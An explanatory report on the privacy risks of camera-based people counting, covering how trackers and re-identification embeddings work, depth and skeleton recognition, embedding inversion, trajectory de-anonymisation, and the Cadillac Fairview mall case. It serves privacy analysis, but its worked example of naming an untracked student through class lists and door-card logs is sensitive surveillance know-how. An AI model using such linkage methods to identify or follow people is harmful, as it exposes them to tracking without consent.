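# Privacy risks of camera-based people counting and tracking, and whether processing video on edge devices reduces them

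## How does a camera turn passers-by into a count?

Camera-based people counting uses video and image-analysis software to measure how many people pass a point or occupy a space. Shops use it to plan staffing, universities to find half-empty lecture halls, bus companies to plan timetables, and city governments to notice when a square is getting too crowded. The result is an aggregate, a statistic about a group, such as 212 people coming through the north door between nine and ten. It contains no names or faces. But most counters get this figure by detecting each person and following them through the picture, which creates data about individuals. Someone then has to decide where those data go and when to delete them.

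One way to reduce the privacy risks is to analyse the video on an edge device, meaning the camera itself or a small computer beside it, and send only totals to the cloud, meaning a company's remote servers. Whether this works depends on what data the counter produces about each passer-by at each step.

Cameras are one of several types of sensor used to detect or count people. An infrared beam across a door frame registers each interruption, while a motion detector on the ceiling registers only whether anyone is in the room. For some years, Wi-Fi sensors could also measure how crowds moved, because every phone broadcast a fixed hardware address that let one sensor recognise a phone another had picked up. Phones now randomise those addresses, and Marzani, van Ede and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for turning to cameras in *Head Count*.

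### One person through a doorway

Counting the people in an area and counting the people who cross a line are different problems, as Sun, Akhtar and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmark data and method for real-time people counting in cluttered scenes*, point out. For an area, one picture is enough. Amsterdam ran a system of this sort, Public Eye, from 2019 to 2021. City staff marked the heads in sample images, and software trained on those images estimated how many people were standing on a square or boulevard, according to the Algorithm Register's *Public Eye* entry. (The register is a Dutch public list of algorithms that government bodies use.)

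To count people going through a doorway, the software needs a sequence of pictures, because it has to establish that someone was on one side and later on the other. Sun and colleagues list older methods that register changes in a row of stripes across the threshold without detecting individuals, but these methods strictly limit the camera's angle and the scene. The usual method today is to follow each person.

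When a woman walks into a library beneath a camera that records 25 frames a second, the software runs a detector on each frame. The detector is a neural network trained to find people, and it returns a rectangle around her (a bounding box) and a confidence score. It processes each frame separately, so a second piece of software, the tracker, links her rectangles from one frame to the next.

Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, set out the standard procedure. From the woman's recent positions a Kalman filter, a method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts where her rectangle should be in the new frame, typically on the assumption that she keeps a constant speed and direction. The tracker then compares each newly detected rectangle with the prediction. The usual measure is intersection over union:

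IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union is the area that two rectangles share, divided by the area they cover together. Identical rectangles score 1 and separate ones 0. If a woman's rectangle measures 100 by 200 pixels and is 10 pixels to the side of its predicted position, the shared area is 90 × 200 and the combined area is 110 × 200, which gives a score of 0.82. The rectangle of a man on the far side of the door scores 0 against her predicted position. When many people are in view, the Hungarian algorithm matches them all at once by finding the set of pairs with the highest total score.

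When a confident detection matches no existing track, the tracker starts a new one. A track is the record of one person followed from frame to frame by one camera, under a temporary number. The tracker confirms the track only after it has lasted a minimum number of frames, to filter out false detections. If the person drops out of view, the tracker keeps predicting their position for a set number of frames and then abandons the track. If they reappear after that, they get a new number. SORT, a simple tracker on which many later ones build, deletes a track after one missed frame, according to *Comparative study of multi-person tracking methods* (2023).

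*Does Appearance Help?* (2026) notes that overlap alone works badly in crowds and when someone stays hidden for long. DeepSORT, a successor to SORT, added appearance as a second clue. The software crops the person out of the frame and passes the image through another neural network. The network outputs an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that images of the same person give similar lists. Yang and colleagues keep a running average of the embeddings for each track, giving the old average 90% of the weight and the new embedding 10% at every frame. Trackers commonly score a possible match by a weighted sum of the distances in position and appearance.

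Yang and colleagues use a network from a toolkit for person re-identification, which means matching sightings of the same person across cameras or times, without necessarily knowing the person's name. A counter that matches people by appearance therefore contains a re-identification tool, even if it uses the tool only to keep track of someone hidden behind a pillar for a second.

The last step is to decide whether track 47 counts as a crossing. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) gives a fully specified set of rules for this. The system reduces the rectangle to a single point, the middle of its lower edge, roughly where her feet are, and draws a zone on either side of a virtual line. A possible crossing occurs when the point appears in the opposite zone from its last one. The point must then get at least a fifth of a body height into the new zone within two seconds. Repeated crossings by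 the same track in the same direction, no more than two seconds apart, merge into one, so that hesitating on the threshold does not inflate the count. At least half of the points in the second before and the second after the crossing must lie on the expected side. If track 47 passes these checks, the total for "in" goes up by one.

The method works less well for people who are hidden behind others. In the tunnels of a football stadium, the counter that He and colleagues tried matched 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people, but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden. On public videos of dense crowds, three common trackers recovered 39% to 47% of crossings at low visibility and at least 98% at high visibility.

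In He and colleagues' test, appearance embeddings did not help a tracker called BoT-SORT recover low-visibility crossings. It recovered 84 of 180 without embeddings and 81 with them. One tracker on two video sequences is limited evidence, but the result suggests that a simple doorway counter may lose no accuracy by leaving out embeddings, which are the more revealing data.

### The data produced on the way

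By the time the woman is inside the library, the counter may have produced six kinds of data about her visit. The table lists them from most to least revealing and shows how long a plain doorway counter needs each one.

| Data | What it contains | How long the counter needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Everything in view: faces, clothes, companions, behaviour | Until the detector has finished with the frame, a fraction of a second |
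| Cropped images | A picture of one person, cut from a frame | Until the software has computed an embedding; never, if it matches by overlap alone |
| Embeddings | Numbers that are similar for images of the same person | While the track lasts, including any time the person is hidden |
| Tracks | A temporary number with positions and times | Until the crossing checks end, about two seconds past the line under the rules of He and colleagues |
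| Single crossing events | A time, a place and a direction | Until the total has gone up by one |
| Totals | A number per direction and period | As long as the operator has a use for it |

The order is rough, because a track that covers half an hour in a market can reveal more than an embedding that is never compared with another. Video also varies in how much it reveals. A depth image, which records distance instead of colour, shows much less of the top of a head than a colour picture does. Sun and colleagues counted bus passengers from above with depth images and reached up to 92% accuracy on a modest 1.7 GHz processor, but they also recorded colour video so that people could verify the counts.

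"Track" is the least precise word in the table. The *Analytics Service Specification* (2025) from ONVIF, a standards body for network cameras, defines a shared format that cameras of different makes can use to describe what is in view. The simplest description gives an object number, a time and a rectangle. Optional fields cover speed and direction, the colour and type of clothing, bags, height, estimated age and gender, a hijab, scars, tattoos, and the cropped image. An operator who keeps "only metadata" may be keeping anything from a moving rectangle to a written description of a person with the photograph attached.

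The temporary number given to a tracked object can also stay in use after the object leaves the doorway. ONVIF provides two features that a doorway counter doesn't need: an operation for renaming an object that re-enters the scene, once the software has worked out which earlier object it was, and a separate unique identifier for linking the output of several analytics modules.

An operator can also keep data for longer than the minimum times. *A Case Study in Responsible AI-Assisted Video Solutions* (Fereydouni, Ebong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracked visitors at a city-centre public market in the United States over 18 days in April and May 2025. The system stored no video, but for each person detected it archived a local tracking number, the rectangle, the time, the camera and an embedding. The paper calls these records anonymized and notes that people can't interpret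 them, but tracking software uses embeddings to tell one person from another.

### Footfall, dwell time and crowd flow

The market kept its records because it wanted to know more than how many people came in. Marzani and colleagues distinguish footfall, the number of people who pass one place in a given time, from crowd flow, the number of people seen at one place who are later seen at another.

Footfall measures how many times people cross a line, so the system doesn't need to keep data about a person after she crosses. It can add one to the count and delete her track with everything attached to it. If she comes back after lunch, the system correctly counts her again.

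Occupancy, the number of people inside at a given moment, can also be calculated without keeping a record of individuals. It is the starting number plus everyone who came in, minus everyone who went out. However, counting errors accumulate in the running total. Sutjarittham (2021), in *Modelling and Optimisation of Resource Usage in an IoT Enabled Smart Campus*, put infrared beam counters on the doors of nine lecture halls at UNSW Sydney. Running totals that started from zero each midnight were off by 31% on average. Calculating attendance separately for each timetabled class reduced the error to 13% without requiring more data about the students.

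To measure dwell time, or how long each visitor stays, the system has to keep a record of each person's track from arrival to departure. Fereydouni and colleagues started a timer when a rectangle in the seating area had been still for two seconds, and they ignored stays under a minute. They capped stays at two hours because periodic restarts of the system reset the tracking numbers.

The average stay is an exception, because an operator can calculate it from totals. In a space that is empty at opening and at closing, the total time spent inside equals the average occupancy multiplied by the opening hours. If a shop averages 30 people over eight hours, the total is 240 person-hours, and dividing that by 960 entries gives an average visit of 15 minutes. Any error in the occupancy figure carries over into the result, and the average doesn't show how stays vary. At the market, it took individual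 tracks to see that half of the recorded stays in the seating area on May 2 were shorter than about 3.6 minutes, while a minority of very long ones raised the mean to 22 minutes.

To count unique visitors, the system must keep information about each person for even longer. To avoid counting the woman twice in one day, it must store something about her on Monday morning that it can compare with her if she returns that afternoon. For a weekly count, it must still have that information if she returns on Friday.

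Measuring crowd flow requires the same kind of comparison between places. If 100 people pass camera A and 100 pass camera B, the totals alone can't show how many passed both, which could be anything from 0 to 100. *Recovering Origin Destination Flows from Bus CCTV* (2025) tried to establish where bus passengers in Nairobi and Kigali got on and off, which works only if each passenger keeps the same number from entry to exit. The results matched manual tallies when the numbers were stable, but the system undercounted by roughly 40% when the detector missed people and numbers switched often.

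Marzani and colleagues see re-identification as the source of the serious privacy risk, because it involves storing and linking information about identifiable people. Their proposal derives an identifier from each face, deletes the picture, and compares identifiers from the two locations under encryption. A library that wants to know how busy its door is doesn't need the identifiers or the scheme.

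### What leaves the camera, and who holds it

Systems also differ in what they send over the network. In the most exposed layout, the camera sends video to a server that counts the people. Public Eye's cameras sent encrypted video to a municipal server, and staff received only the number of people. The system deleted the images as soon as it had counted, except for about 300 per location, and about 1,000 of Dam Square, which the city kept to train the software. The American market also sent video over Wi-Fi to a server on the premises. In both cases the footage stayed on the operator's own equipment, but the same layout could send it to a company in another country.

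In a second layout, the camera detects people itself and sends out tracks or embeddings, so a description of each person can leave the camera even if no video does. ONVIF's *Profile M* covers cameras that stream object descriptions and counting events, including over MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices. The ONVIF specification includes cloud vendors among the intended recipients.

In the third layout, the camera sends only totals. When an Axis camera counts people crossing a line, it sends the type of object and the running totals since the last reset. When it counts people in an area, it sends the number present. An administrator picks these functions from a menu that, according to Axis' *Solution overview*, also includes alerts for crossing a line or staying in an area too long.

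"Totals only" describes only the data a camera routinely sends. One of the cameras that Sutjarittham tested counted people on the device itself and neither stored nor transmitted any pictures, but anyone who could log in to it could still view the live image.

The word "edge" is similarly loose. In *Edge-Based Video Analytics*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) count on-site server clusters and computers at mobile phone masts as edge servers, and they describe designs in which many cameras share one server. In such a system, video leaves the camera. Some of the designs they survey also upload relevant parts of the footage to a central controller. So a buyer who is told only that processing happens "at the edge" can't tell which layout they are getting.

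The operator, meaning the university, shop, bus company or city that wants the count, is the most obvious holder of the data. An installer with an administrator's password may also have access. The vendor may run the analysis or receive data for support, and a cloud host may store the results. In a Dutch municipal project listed in the Algorithm Register, Natix, a supplier in Hamburg, processed the camera footage under a contract. Sutjarittham rejected every sensor that sent its data to the vendor's cloud, partly to keep the data on campus and partly so the university wouldn't have to pay a vendor for access to its own figures.

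How much of this an operator needs should depend on the purpose. UNSW needed only headcounts to assign classes to rooms by attendance instead of enrolment, which Sutjarittham calculated could save over 10% of room costs. Amsterdam wanted to know when to put up direction signs or make a street one-way, and the city considered 70% accuracy sufficient (it got about 90%). The Hague's *Pressure measurement* entry in the Algorithm Register lists a people counter under public order and safety. The American market wanted to advise its stallholders on layout, staffing and rents, so it used paths and lengths of stay. A count at the bus door shows how full the bus is, but planning routes around actual journeys requires matching people between stops.

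### Three different harms

People who object to counting cameras may have quite different things in mind, and each depends on different data.

Naming someone means attaching an identity to a record. With video, a colleague recognising a face can be enough. Records lower down the table have to be combined with a second source of information. For example, a crossing event at 07:42:10 contains no name, but if the building's access log shows a single badge at that door at that moment, the two records together identify the person.

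An operator can follow someone without identifying them. The operator can learn that number 47 comes every Tuesday, sits alone and leaves by the side door, and a guard can stop her there. This harm requires a lasting record, either one long track or embeddings good enough to join short tracks. How well the embeddings work when no face is visible therefore matters a great deal.

A camera system can monitor a group without keeping records of individuals. One Dutch municipality filmed people on a promenade to measure what it called group dynamics, with the aim of efficient enforcement on crowds. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the algorithm was not meant to recognise anyone and the footage was deleted after a few seconds. According to another entry, Amsterdam supports public order enforcement with software that detects the shapes of vehicles and flows of people, also without facial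 recognition. Deleting the video does little for someone who doesn't want enforcers sent wherever people gather, because they are sent on the basis of the figure the system produces.

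## Can people be recognised from tracking data without their faces?

Tracking software computes embeddings so that it can recognise a person again after she walks behind a pillar. An operator could use the same embeddings to look for her at another door an hour later, or in last week's records. Many counting cameras hang from the ceiling and rarely capture a face, and some systems blur faces or store no pictures. The privacy risk therefore depends on how well software can recognise someone from clothes, build, way of walking or route.

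### How a search works

In *IIT Patna at "ICPR 2026 TVRID Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification"*, Kumar, Pati and colleagues (2026) trained a re-identification network for ceiling cameras on labelled pictures of 62 people, teaching it to sort the pictures by person. They then removed the last layer, which did the sorting, and kept the embedding, the 512 numbers that the network computes just before that layer. Training has tuned these numbers to whatever distinguishes one person from another, so they can also distinguish people who were not among the 62.

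Other developers train on distances directly. Joseph and Peleg (2025), in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics*, use a formula called the triplet loss, which compares three recordings at a time:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α)

Recordings a and p show the same person, n shows someone else, d is the distance between two embeddings, and α is a margin, here 0.3. If a and p are 0.2 apart and a and n are 0.4 apart, the loss is 0.1, and training adjusts the network to bring a and p closer together and move n further from a. If a and p stay 0.2 apart, the loss falls to zero once a and n are at least 0.5 apart, and training makes no further adjustment for these three recordings.

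To search for a woman who has just entered the library, the system computes an embedding of her picture, the query. It compares the query with every embedding in a stored collection, the gallery. Kumar and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers:

D(q, g) = ‖v_q − v_g‖

The system then sorts the gallery from the smallest distance to the largest. Sorting doesn't require names, but if a gallery picture is labelled with a name, a match to that picture also supplies that name.

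Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the best match returned is the right person. Mean average precision, or mAP, also reflects how high the other correct matches rank. Suppose the gallery holds three pictures of the woman, and they come first, third and sixth in the results. The share of correct results down to each of those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. These average 0.72, which is the average precision of this search, and mAP is the mean over all searches. Rank-1 accuracy counts this search as a complete success, even though three strangers rank above her last picture. Someone who wants to reconstruct her whole week needs a high mAP, because they have to find every sighting.

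### What blurring faces changed

In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) found that hiding faces made very little difference to these scores. They ran a face detector over five public collections of pedestrian pictures, including one filmed outside a campus supermarket and another on Duke University's campus, and blurred each face it found strongly enough to remove fine detail. They then tested six re-identification models.

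Average rank-1 accuracy was 66.69% on the original pictures. It fell to 65.45% when the researchers gave the same models blurred pictures, and recovered to 66.25% when they retrained the models on blurred pictures. The best model scored 95.5% on the original supermarket pictures, 95.2% after retraining on blurred ones, and 94.5% when the faces were blacked out.

The detector missed about one face in ten in some of the collections, so a few faces stayed visible. Even so, if the models had relied heavily on faces, blurring nine out of ten would have lowered their scores by far more than half a point. Dietlmeier and colleagues concluded that researchers could blur faces before publishing a collection and still use it to develop re-identification. Blurring does less for the people in the pictures, since software could still follow them from camera to camera about as well as before.

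Those models are six years old, and clothes, hair and bags were still fully visible. More recent experiments remove much more than the face.

### Recognition from the ceiling

The International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR) held a competition in 2026 on recognising people from directly above. Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas recorded 86 people with four ceiling cameras (*ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification*, 2026). Each camera took colour video and depth images simultaneously at 15 frames a second. The depth images showed the shapes of heads, shoulders and rucksacks but no colours or patterns.

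People walked a short route that included a stepladder, and cameras recorded them on the way in and on the way out. Three cameras pointed down, one at flat ground, one at people climbing and one at people descending. A fourth filmed the route at an angle. A typical passage took about 15 seconds, and each camera had the person in view for two or three seconds.

The organisers set three kinds of search: colour against colour, depth against depth, and colour against depth. For each kind, they averaged the results of three tests, in which entrants had to match people going in with people coming out under the same camera, people climbing with people descending, and people on flat ground with people in the angled view. The competition drew 147 registrations and 33 final entries, though not every team attempted all three kinds of search.

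| Search | Best rank-1 accuracy | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour against colour | 100% | 91.92% | 85.73% |
| Depth against depth | 98.86% | 30.55% | 47.10% |
| Colour against depth | 99.84% | 8.79% | 30.39% |

The best depth entry scored far higher than the median. Ten of the 28 teams that attempted depth scored above 80%. Five others had exactly the same score, 22.41%, which suggests that they submitted much the same model. The median is a fair guide to how hard the task is for a team without a good method, but it understates the privacy risk, because anyone who wants to recognise people can copy a method that worked.

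The winning depth team trained its network on colour and depth recordings of the same people, teaching it to give both types of recording similar embeddings, but the network searched with depth alone in the test. Kumar and colleagues started with a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on only the competition's depth images, which they converted into false-colour pictures so that the network could use them. Their network reached 90.42% with 2.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small for image recognition.

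Success at matching colour images with depth images matters wherever a building has both kinds of camera. A depth counter over the door may not record a recognisable picture, but an operator could try to match its records with footage from the security camera in the hall. Delécluse and colleagues describe depth as "privacy-enhancing, but not automatically privacy-guaranteeing".

However, the figures come from a very easy test. The organisers provided pictures of 62 of the 86 people for training, which left at most 24 for the final test. Random guessing among 24 people is right about 4% of the time. In a university with 20,000 students, many more people have similar heads, shoulders and coats. The training pictures also came from the same four cameras as the test pictures, so the networks had already adapted to the cameras' exact angles and heights.

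The sightings were also close together in time. Someone who walks in and shortly afterwards walks out presumably has the same coat, shoes and bag both times. Depth data omits a rucksack's colour but keeps its outline, and the competition didn't test whether systems were recognising people's bodies or their bags. The results are good evidence that using only a depth sensor doesn't stop an operator from linking sightings minutes apart in a small group, such as the staff on one office corridor. They don't show that anyone could recognise a visitor days later among thousands of people.

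### Shops and changed clothes

Competitions normally guarantee that the right person is in the gallery. In a shop, many people have never visited before, so the system also needs a threshold, a distance beyond which it treats someone as new. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) note in *From Measurement to Mitigation* that face-recognition operators aim for false-match rates between one in a million and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. At one in 10,000, a newcomer compared with 5,000 stored people has roughly a 40% chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but also makes the system miss more returning customers.

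Brkljač and Brkljač (2025), in *Person detection and re-identification in open-world settings of retail stores*, tested a cheap system under such conditions. Its 61-gram camera board ran both detection and re-identification on the device, using existing models that they didn't retrain for the location. It processed about 4 to 12 frames a second. The system often matched people correctly, including in poor light and in a crowded room. But when someone turned round while walking, or left and came back, it tended to give them a new identity. It also mistook some arrangements of objects in a shop for people and gave them their own identities.

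Brkljač and Brkljač report what they saw but give no accuracy figures, so their demonstration doesn't show how far performance drops between a competition and a shop. It does show the kind of mistake a real operator would face. A missed match accidentally gives the customer some protection, but a false match can harm her by adding a stranger's movements to her record. The demonstration also shows that an edge device can re-identify people itself, so processing video locally doesn't prevent re-identification.

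Clothes are the most obvious change in a person's appearance from one day to the next, so Joseph and Peleg discarded everything except the skeleton. Pose-estimation software marked 33 points on the body in every frame, and their network received only the positions of those points and a confidence score for each. The network turned 50 frames, a little over three seconds of video, into an embedding of 512 numbers that reflects the body's proportions and movement.

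The method was tested on CCVID, a public collection of video clips showing 226 people in two to five outfits each, with 75 of the people set aside for training. Its rank-1 accuracy was 92.7%, even with every gallery clip of the person in the same outfit excluded. The best of the methods it was compared with, which used appearance and faces, reached 90.5% on the same test.

But the 92.7% depends on having more than three seconds of video. With a single segment, the network found the right person only 54.8% of the time. Re-ranking, which favours gallery clips that also have the query among their own closest matches, raised this to 63.1%. Voting ranks all the candidates separately for each segment of a clip, giving one point to the first, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. Voting without re-ranking raised accuracy to 88.1%, and using both gave 92.7%.

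Recognition therefore depends heavily on the length of the track. A camera that films someone crossing a threshold records two or three seconds of weak evidence, while one that follows them down a long corridor records many segments, so the others can outweigh a mistake in one. Recognition is also easier in CCVID than in a real building, because everyone in its gallery is the subject of a search at some point. Still, a system that exports only stick figures may export enough information to recognise people in different clothes.

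### Why an anonymiser needs a determined attacker

One response is to alter the skeletons before sharing them, then test whether existing recognition software fails on the altered data. However, the software may fail because the altered skeletons look unlike those it was trained on, even if plenty of identifying information remains.

Carr, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, measured how misleading this test can be. Their anonymiser shifts each joint slightly in every frame, by an amount that depends on how the person has moved so far. They applied it to recordings of 40 people performing everyday actions and tried two attacks. In the simpler attack, the attacker trained recognition software on ordinary recordings of the 40 people and used it unchanged. In the stronger one, the attacker also had access to the anonymiser, passed the labelled recordings through it and trained the software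 on the output.

On the original skeletons, a standard network identified the right person in 75.4% of clips. On the altered skeletons, the unchanged network identified 10.36%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. After retraining on altered skeletons, the same type of network reached 43.4%, and the strongest attacker reached 49.3%. The anonymiser alters skeletons in a consistent way, so a network trained on altered examples can learn which personal traits survive. Carr and colleagues say their method "reduces identity leakage; it does not anonymize".

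An older anonymiser they tested, which alters each frame separately, did worse. The share of clips identified rose from 44.27% to 69.4% once the attacker retrained. Retraining had a similar but smaller effect in the face-blurring study, where it recovered most of the small amount of accuracy lost to blurring.

The risk also varies widely between people. Even in the simpler attack, one network identified the most exposed person in 43.9% of their clips, but the median person in fewer than 2%. An average therefore understates the risk to people with the most distinctive walks.

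Stronger alteration hides identity better but makes the data less useful. When the researchers replaced each person's body proportions with somebody else's, a retrained attacker identified the person in only 12.2% of clips. But software that names the action in a clip, such as drinking or sitting down, was right only 55.4% of the time after retraining, against 89.1% on the originals and 83.9% with the newer anonymiser. People who study movement face this trade-off, but a doorway counter needs neither joints nor actions, so it can avoid the problem by never storing skeletons.

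An unrelated system with the same name, *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026), protects bystanders from cameras in smart glasses. It covers every detected person with a plain grey rectangle before the video leaves the glasses. Software that recognises people by their silhouettes then performed no better than chance (10.86%, against 11.12% for guessing). This looks encouraging for counters that keep only rectangles, but the software had not been retrained on rectangles. The researchers did use a retrained attacker to test the altered pose data that the glasses send to a cloud service. Its rank-1 accuracy was 26.20%, down from 90.25% on unaltered poses, so about a quarter of searches still succeeded.

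### Can someone turn an embedding back into a picture?

Model inversion attacks try to rebuild a picture from an embedding, and they work well on face-recognition embeddings. Companies sometimes present embeddings as harmless because nobody can look at a list of 512 numbers and see a person, but that reasoning ignores these attacks.

In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has stolen one embedding and can use the recognition network that produced it, but has no photograph or name. They start with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic pictures of faces. They choose, from 1,000 noise patterns, the three that produce faces with embeddings closest to the stolen one. They then adjust the noise in small steps, comparing each new face's embedding with the stolen one, until the two are about as similar as embeddings from two photographs of the same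 person can be. Stopping there prevents the picture from being fitted to quirks of that network that others don't share. The process takes about one and a half to four minutes per face.

The attack counted as successful when the rebuilt face matched other real photographs of the same person, and success rates were averaged over four recognition networks. It succeeded in 84.42% to 92.87% of comparisons against two systems designed to prevent inversion. Ten volunteers also looked at faces rebuilt from one of these systems and picked the right person from three similar-looking candidates about 81% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Ten people is a small panel, but the result makes it unlikely that the rebuilt faces are recognisable only to software.

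Embeddings from general-purpose image networks are much harder to invert than those from a face-recognition network. George and colleagues, who work at the identity-verification company Persona, tested four inversion methods on one face-recognition network and four general networks. The general networks, which people use to find similar pictures or detect copies, weren't trained to tell individuals apart. The methods rebuilt a matching face from 67% to 100% of the face-recognition embeddings, but from between zero and a few per cent of the general ones.

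Embeddings can contain personal information even when inversion fails. George and colleagues also trained a simple matcher on the embeddings and set it to accept very few pairs of photographs showing different people. On one collection of celebrity photographs, it still recognised 16% to 20% of pairs showing the same person from the embeddings of CLIP, a widely used general-purpose network, compared with about 94% for face recognition. They point out that inversion results depend on the generator and the attacker's effort.

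Neither of these studies tested the whole-body embeddings that people-tracking software uses, so their success rates for faces don't show how well an attack on those embeddings would work. The embeddings ought to contain a lot of personal information, because developers train whole-body networks to tell individuals apart, as they do with face recognition. But the pictures are small and the face may cover only a few pixels, so a successful attack might produce a figure in a red coat with no recognisable features.

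An intruder may not need to rebuild a picture to find someone. The American market from the previous section archived an embedding for every person its system detected over 18 days. Someone with that archive, the same network and a photograph of a woman taken at the market could compute an embedding from the photograph and search the archive for her, because the embeddings were designed for matching images of the same person.

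### How few points single out a path

After all pictures, skeletons and embeddings are deleted, trajectories remain, which are the positions of people over time. A trajectory can identify someone because few people go to the same places at the same times. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013), the classic study of human movement records, found that four known places and times are enough to distinguish most people, according to *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (Ströbl and Kapp, 2025).

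Researchers call this property unicity. To measure it, they pick a person at random, take m points from that person's trajectory, and check whether anyone else's trajectory contains them all:

U(m) = probability that exactly one trajectory contains all m points

In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) applied the measure to a public collection of phone trajectories from 100,000 people in Japan. The publishers had removed names and replaced map coordinates and dates with positions on an unlabelled grid and day numbers from 0 to 74. Mishra and colleagues first undid this protection. They rotated and flipped the grid, compared the density of people in each version with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, and found that Nagoya fitted almost perfectly.

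The dates could be worked out from people's activity. A weekly rhythm showed which days were weekends, but on five other days, including a Tuesday, people also behaved as if they were off work. Between 2015 and 2024, only the run of dates beginning on September 15, 2019 had public holidays on those five days. The Tuesday was the holiday for the emperor's enthronement ceremony. Day 27, when activity collapsed, was the day Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan.

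With real places and dates restored, one known point singled out about 13% of people, two points about 97%, and three or more nearly everyone. With some uncertainty about the time, two points still singled out between 75% and 90%. Home area and work area together were enough to single out 68% of people. The researchers did not attach names to the trajectories, so these figures measure how often a trajectory is unique. To name its owner, an attacker would still have to know where a particular person had been.

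In all of that data, each phone user had a lasting number. A natural precaution is to remove the number, which leaves only separate trips in the file. Ströbl and Kapp tested this precaution on 1,186 trips made over two weeks by 74 people in Berlin, mostly university students.

Their method rejoins the trips using people's ordinary habits. If one trip ends at a place and another soon starts there, with no other trips nearby, they probably belong to the same person. Places where trips start in the morning and end in the evening are probably homes. Two groups of trips that share an unusual destination are more likely to belong to the same person than two that share a busy station.

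Ströbl and Kapp then assumed that an attacker knew four random points on a student's trips. They scored the attack from 0 to 1, where a high score meant finding most of the student's trips without including other people's. The median score was 0.72. For the most exposed quarter of the students, the attacker recovered 86% of their trips on average, and 4% of the trips in the result belonged to someone else. In a comparable collection from Beijing, the median was 0.28. People there who went to places few others visited were easier to pick out. The number of trips someone had made had no clear effect in either city.

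Cutting between 100 and 300 metres off both ends of each trip, a common way of hiding where people live, lowered the Berlin median by 0.15 but didn't help in Beijing. In camera systems, then, giving a person a new number every time she appears may not stop her records from being linked if the data include enough of her routine.

### An unnamed path across a campus

Suppose a university uses re-identification to measure how students move between buildings. It stores no pictures or names, but one Tuesday it records the path of a person it labels number 47. She enters the mathematics building just before nine, the language centre before eleven and the chemistry building before two. Between the second and third visits she spends 40 minutes at the counselling service.

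An administrator with access to class lists can look up which classes were being held in those buildings. The nine o'clock mathematics lecture has 180 students. The language class at eleven has 24, five of whom are also on the mathematics list. Only one of those five has a chemistry practical at two. The administrator now has a probable name for the student who visited a counsellor. A classmate who knows her timetable could instead start with her name and look for the path that fits.

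Timetables are uncertain evidence because students skip classes and visit buildings for other reasons. A door-card log is more reliable. At 13:57 the student opens the laboratory with her card and holds the door open, so three people go in within ten seconds, and the log and camera data together leave three candidates. At 16:20 her card opens the bicycle store, and two people enter. Only number 47 is in both groups, so these two ordinary log entries, which the staff who run the doors can see, are enough to link her name to the tracking data for her entire day.

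The log would reveal far less if the university had only counted people at each door and deleted every track after the crossing. It would still show that she had opened two doors, but there would be no recorded path to the counselling service to link to her name.

### Phone trajectories and camera tracks

The Japanese percentages don't apply directly to camera data. A phone goes nearly everywhere with its owner, and the researchers had 75 days of records linked by an ID number that stayed the same, including nights at home and days at work. An ordinary camera track often lasts only a few seconds and may show only someone walking through a door that thousands of other people use. One camera rarely covers both a person's home and their workplace.

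Camera tracks, though, are much more precise than the phone data, which placed people on a grid of 200 by 200 cells covering a whole city region. A camera can place them to within a step and a fraction of a second, so an observer who knows exactly when a colleague came through the door can pick out her track from a single point. The observer learns almost nothing new from three seconds of walking, so the danger comes from whatever other data the system has linked to the track.

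Cameras also record people who never agreed to carry a tracking app and who can't avoid being tracked by leaving a phone at home. If an operator links many cameras, gives returning people the same number and keeps the records for weeks, they start to resemble a phone trajectory, with far finer detail inside buildings. Re-identification errors will break some paths and mix up others, as they did in the shop demonstration, but the operator can limit the danger more reliably by keeping tracks short, storing no embeddings and leaving the cameras unlinked.

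## What has happened when footage and tracking data were stored?

The best-documented cases involve shopping-mall directories, a university research project and security cameras. None involves a simple doorway counter, but these systems produced the same kinds of data that a counter creates while counting, such as video, embeddings and tracks. Outsiders uncovered all of these cases, which suggests that others remain unknown.

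### Five million faces in a mall database

In July 2018, news media reported on a photograph posted on Reddit of a directory screen in a Calgary shopping mall. The screen showed program code that included the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The directory, a touch-screen map with a camera behind the glass, belonged to Cadillac Fairview, one of the largest owners of malls and offices in North America. The privacy commissioners for Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated together, and their findings appear in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020).

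From May 31 to July 31, 2018, Cadillac Fairview ran face-analysis software on directories in 12 malls to count visitors and estimate their ages and genders. The company told the commissioners that it did all processing locally and in real time, and that it kept only anonymous estimates of age and gender.

The commissioners confirmed part of this. When someone stood in front of a directory, the software found the face, held a picture of it in memory for a few milliseconds and gave it a random number. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, turned the picture into an embedding. The software estimated how likely the person was to be male or female and to belong to each of eight age groups, and it overwrote the picture.

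But the directories also sent the embeddings to Mappedin, the contractor that supplied the software, along with the age and gender estimates, the time, the mall, the camera and the random number. Investigators discovered this by analysing data copied from a directory. They then obtained Mappedin's database, which held 5,061,324 embeddings. If they all date from those two months, Mappedin received about 6,800 per mall per day. Nobody knows how many people they came from, because one person could produce several.

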